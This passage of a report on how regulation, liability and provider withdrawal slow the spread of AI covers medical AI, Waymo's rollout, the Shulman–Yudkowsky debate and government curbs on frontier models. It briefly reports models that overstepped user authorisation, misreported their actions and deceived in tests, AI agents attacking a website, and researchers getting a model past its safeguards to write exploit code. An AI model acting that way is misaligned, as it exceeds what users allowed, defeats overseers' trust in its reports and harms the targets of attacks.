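Approval didn't make AI eye exams common. Researchers searched a large set of American insurance records and found only about 15,000 claims for the exams up to mid-2023, though more than 30 million Americans have diabetes. The records are incomplete, but the gap is large. Besides an approved test, a clinic needed a camera, someone to operate it and an insurer willing to pay.

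Approval also slows cloud delivery somewhat, because the maker of an approved device may need another review before making a significant change. Since the end of 2024, FDA guidance has let companies agree on some future changes with the agency in advance, which should shorten the wait for improvements the maker can foresee.

In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy or make treatment decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, and Nevada passed a similar law that year. Therapists in Illinois can still use AI for administrative work. These laws cover products and services offered as therapy, so they do little to stop someone from telling a general chatbot about their depression.

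Utah, by contrast, began a trial in January 2026 in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor. The trial covered about 190 common medicines and excluded often-misused painkillers. Doctronic charged $4 for each renewal and took out malpractice insurance for the AI. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI could work alone.

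If doctors found no mistakes in 250 reviews, Utah could be 95% confident that the AI made mistakes less than about 1.2% of the time. Suppose a doctor earns $150 an hour and takes two minutes to check a renewal, so each check costs $5. Under the delegation rule from earlier in the report, skipping the check then makes sense only if the average mistake costs less than about $400. That may be true of a repeat prescription for a mild allergy, but not of a drug that can cause a fatal interaction. Restricting the trial to lower-risk medicines therefore matters as much as the number of reviews.

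### Waymo, one city at a time

Self-driving cars have the best-documented path from demonstration to paid service. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, began as a Google project in 2009.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | A blind man rides alone in a Google car on public roads in Austin |
| December 2018 | Waymo sells rides near Phoenix, with a safety driver in most cars |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens rides without a driver to the public in Phoenix |
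| August 2023 | California allows Waymo to charge for driverless rides at any hour in San Francisco |
| November 2024 | Anyone in Los Angeles can book a ride |
| 2025 | Service starts in Austin and Atlanta |
| September 2026 | Waymo operates in 13 metropolitan areas |

Regulators caused only part of this delay. Waymo faced few legal obstacles in Arizona, yet five years passed between the ride in Austin and the public driverless service in Phoenix, because Waymo was still improving the system and being careful with it. California's rules had a clearer effect. Waymo could give the public free driverless rides there for about nine months before the state let it charge for them.

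Waymo expanded faster in later cities. It opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on the same day (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). AT&T's dial exchanges had followed a similar pattern, with a long first stage and then a procedure the company could repeat.

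Waymo completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That is about 51,000 rides a day, or one for every 770 Californians. Nearly half the miles the cars drove carried no passenger. Even with every permit, Waymo has to buy cars, charge them and send them where people are, so a purely digital service would take less time to grow after approval.

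Waymo's service is big enough to worry other drivers. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The timing alone can't prove that Waymo was the cause.

Regulators can also withdraw permission quickly. Cruise, a Waymo rival controlled by General Motors, won the right to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco on the same day as Waymo. In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying in part that the company had withheld information about the accident. Cruise then stopped all its driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors ended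 its funding for the service in December 2024, while Waymo continued to operate.

### How much of the economy regulation can block

Yudkowsky thinks regulation and general dysfunction will prevent most of the economic gains AI could bring before it becomes extremely powerful. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the transcript of a 2021 conversation, he expects world output to grow at an ordinary rate until shortly before advanced AI ends the world, and says growth may not change even then. Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, shares much of his concern about the danger but rejects what he calls the story that regulation strangles every big economic gain.

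Shulman went through the American economy sector by sector. Manufacturing is worth trillions of dollars, current law allows robotic factories, and companies can build new ones wherever the rules are most favorable. Warehouses face little regulation. Restaurants, grocery shops and hotels together are worth about a trillion dollars, and most uses of AI for taking orders or tracking stock are legal. Finance is worth over a trillion dollars and has room for AI in sales and management. Software is worth close to half a trillion, and almost nobody regulates how companies write it. Even in medicine and law, he argued, a licensed person could carry out an AI's advice and serve many more clients.

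He thought AI that could do all this would more than double output. But much of his list depends on machines. A better language model could reach programmers and sales staff through their existing computers, while factories and warehouses would need robots that were good and cheap enough. The lack of a legal barrier in those sectors doesn't remove the physical delays described earlier in the report.

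Yudkowsky replied that many legal and useful things still don't happen. For example, he said, cities could have put 99%-reliable robotic cars on roads with fences and electronic gates, but none did. He also argued that Shulman's style of reasoning, applied in early 2020, would have predicted that some country would rush out mRNA vaccines long before American regulators approved them. It seemed to him that Shulman's account didn't specify how much to allow for disaster.

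Shulman answered that past growth figures already include the normal amount of folly, so a forecast based on them doesn't need to add it again. He also said that pharmaceuticals are in the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy. He said he had lost an even-money bet that the United States would control the pandemic, but had correctly bet that vaccine approval and rollout would be the fastest in history.

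The evidence since 2021 favours Shulman on whether regulators would allow driverless cars at all. In 2021 he noted that Waymo didn't seem to have reached human accident rates. Waymo's researchers later found far fewer injury crashes over about 57 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, and regulators in several states have let the service grow. Yudkowsky has a better case on timing, since most American cities still have no driverless taxi service. He also distinguished widespread use from economic benefit, saying he wouldn't be shocked if AI translation spread widely but would be much more impressed if it helped more people work across borders.

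AI Futures Project adds that professionals often use AI without asking anyone. It also cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used it daily or several times a week. Like the earlier figure for doctors, these count users, not hours of use.

Professionals can use AI without prior approval because the law already holds them responsible for the result. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Nobody had to approve ChatGPT for legal work, because the lawyers were supposed to check its output. AI can therefore enter regulated professions very quickly, but the checking limits how much time it saves. Shulman describes a licensed person who simply carries out the machine's advice. That person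 could serve many more clients only by checking less, and would be liable for any errors they missed.

Companies that let AI deal with the public can be held liable for its mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about 800 Canadian dollars because its chatbot had misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An airline can afford an occasional bill of that size. A hospital that let an AI prescribe without supervision could face a claim thousands of times larger, so it would need the AI to be more reliable before it stopped checking the prescriptions.

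### When a model disappears for everyone

Unlike a tractor's owner, a customer who uses an AI through the cloud has no copy to keep, so they lose the capability if the provider stops offering it. A government can also end access by ordering just that one company to withdraw it.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a strongly safeguarded version of Mythos 5, a model that only selected security organisations could use. Three days later, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*. The bureau relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The order took effect immediately.

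The order didn't cover Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that a narrow flaw was no reason to recall a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It said it would support a power to block unsafe releases if a law set out a fair and transparent process.

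The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could write the same exploit code. The government may also have had reasons it didn't share. The company was already in a bitter dispute with the administration over military uses of its models, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models*.

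The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The company had added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The suspension cut off people who had never asked the model about security. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, it was the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier AI model, and firms that had built Fable 5 into their systems risked losing service. Anthropic's older models kept working, so most customers had an alternative.

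The possibility of such an outage gives firms a reason not to depend completely on one model. Suppose an AI agent saves a firm $1,000 a day, but the firm loses $10,000 for each day it has neither the agent nor the staff who used to do the work. A 19-day outage would cost $190,000, more than half of a year's savings. The firm could reduce the risk by testing a second supplier in advance or keeping some of the staff, but either would reduce the saving.

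OpenAI faced a milder restriction two weeks after the Fable 5 order. At the administration's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relays a report that Altman told staff the government was "approving access customer by customer". By August, GPT-5.6 Sol was in ChatGPT, so the restriction delayed most people by weeks. A year-long review would have mattered far more, since rivals tend to match a new model within a few months.

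A provider can also withhold one use of a model and sell the rest. In September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber-risk rating, "Critical", and sold the public a version that refused advanced hacking requests. In early November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model for finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of verified security clients. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports OpenAI's claim that researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Withholding one use affects far fewer people than switching off a model. An office worker may never notice the missing hacking ability, but a security firm outside the approved group can't get it at all.

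Sometimes a company cancels a release itself. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it had dropped the plan. It had designed the model to do harder tasks with less human help, which is close to what a drop-in worker would need to do. But in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised or report accurately what it had done, and it was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Reuters and then by Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had improved in other ways, such as avoiding tasks less often.

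OpenAI didn't give a new date, but Hong tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, that autumn. Cancelling a release may therefore delay customers by only a month or two when the developer can fix the problem in the next one. The delay could be much longer if the faults come from the same training that makes an agent good at working alone.

Outside pressure on these decisions has grown since October. In November, California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general described as 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The same month, OpenAI named four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Their reviews could delay some releases, but could also make cautious customers quicker to trust the models that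 pass.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, was among the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. An American order could stop American cloud companies from offering such a model, but it couldn't remove copies people had already downloaded. This makes open-weight models attractive to firms worried about outages.

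The developer of an open-weight model can't force changes on copies people have already downloaded. Anthropic could add a filter for every Fable 5 user in one step, whereas people who run an open-weight model can ignore an update or remove its safeguards. Governments that want to control a capability therefore have to act before someone publishes the weights of a model that has it, and open-weight models currently take some months to catch up with closed ones. Withholding a closed model can give software companies time to fix flaws before attackers get a similar tool, but it can't keep the capability from spreading for long if another developer is willing to publish a model that has it.

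### Work that needs no permission

Regulation, liability and withdrawal by the provider slow the spread of an AI capability most where a mistake can injure someone or where the capability is useful for attacks. They have little effect on a large part of office work.

| Work | Who can block or limit AI | What people can do anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and prescriptions | The FDA and state regulators | Doctors can ask a chatbot and decide for themselves |
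| Therapy | Some states | Therapists can use AI for administrative work |
| Driving | State regulators | Drivers can use assistance features |
| Legal advice and court work | Courts and licensing bodies | Lawyers can use AI for research and drafts that they check |
| Hiring | Discrimination law and, in the EU, the AI Act | Recruiters can use AI for interviews and make the decision themselves |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Governments and AI providers | Programmers can find and fix most ordinary bugs |
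| Reports, spreadsheets, marketing and most programming | Mainly the provider or the employer | Nearly all of it |

The last row includes much of the work in the software, finance and sales sectors on Shulman's list. A firm doing this work still has to protect personal data and answer for false statements in its reports, but it doesn't need a licence to let AI write the reports. If a missing capability made AI much better at this work, regulators' main way to slow its adoption would be to restrict the whole model, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5.

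Governments are buying AI for such work. California, which is suing OpenAI, has also agreed to make ChatGPT available to its state and local employees, with no monthly fee per user and half-price usage. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* reports that in Minnesota, state linguists review translations drafted by ChatGPT, and that work that once took weeks now takes less than 48 hours.
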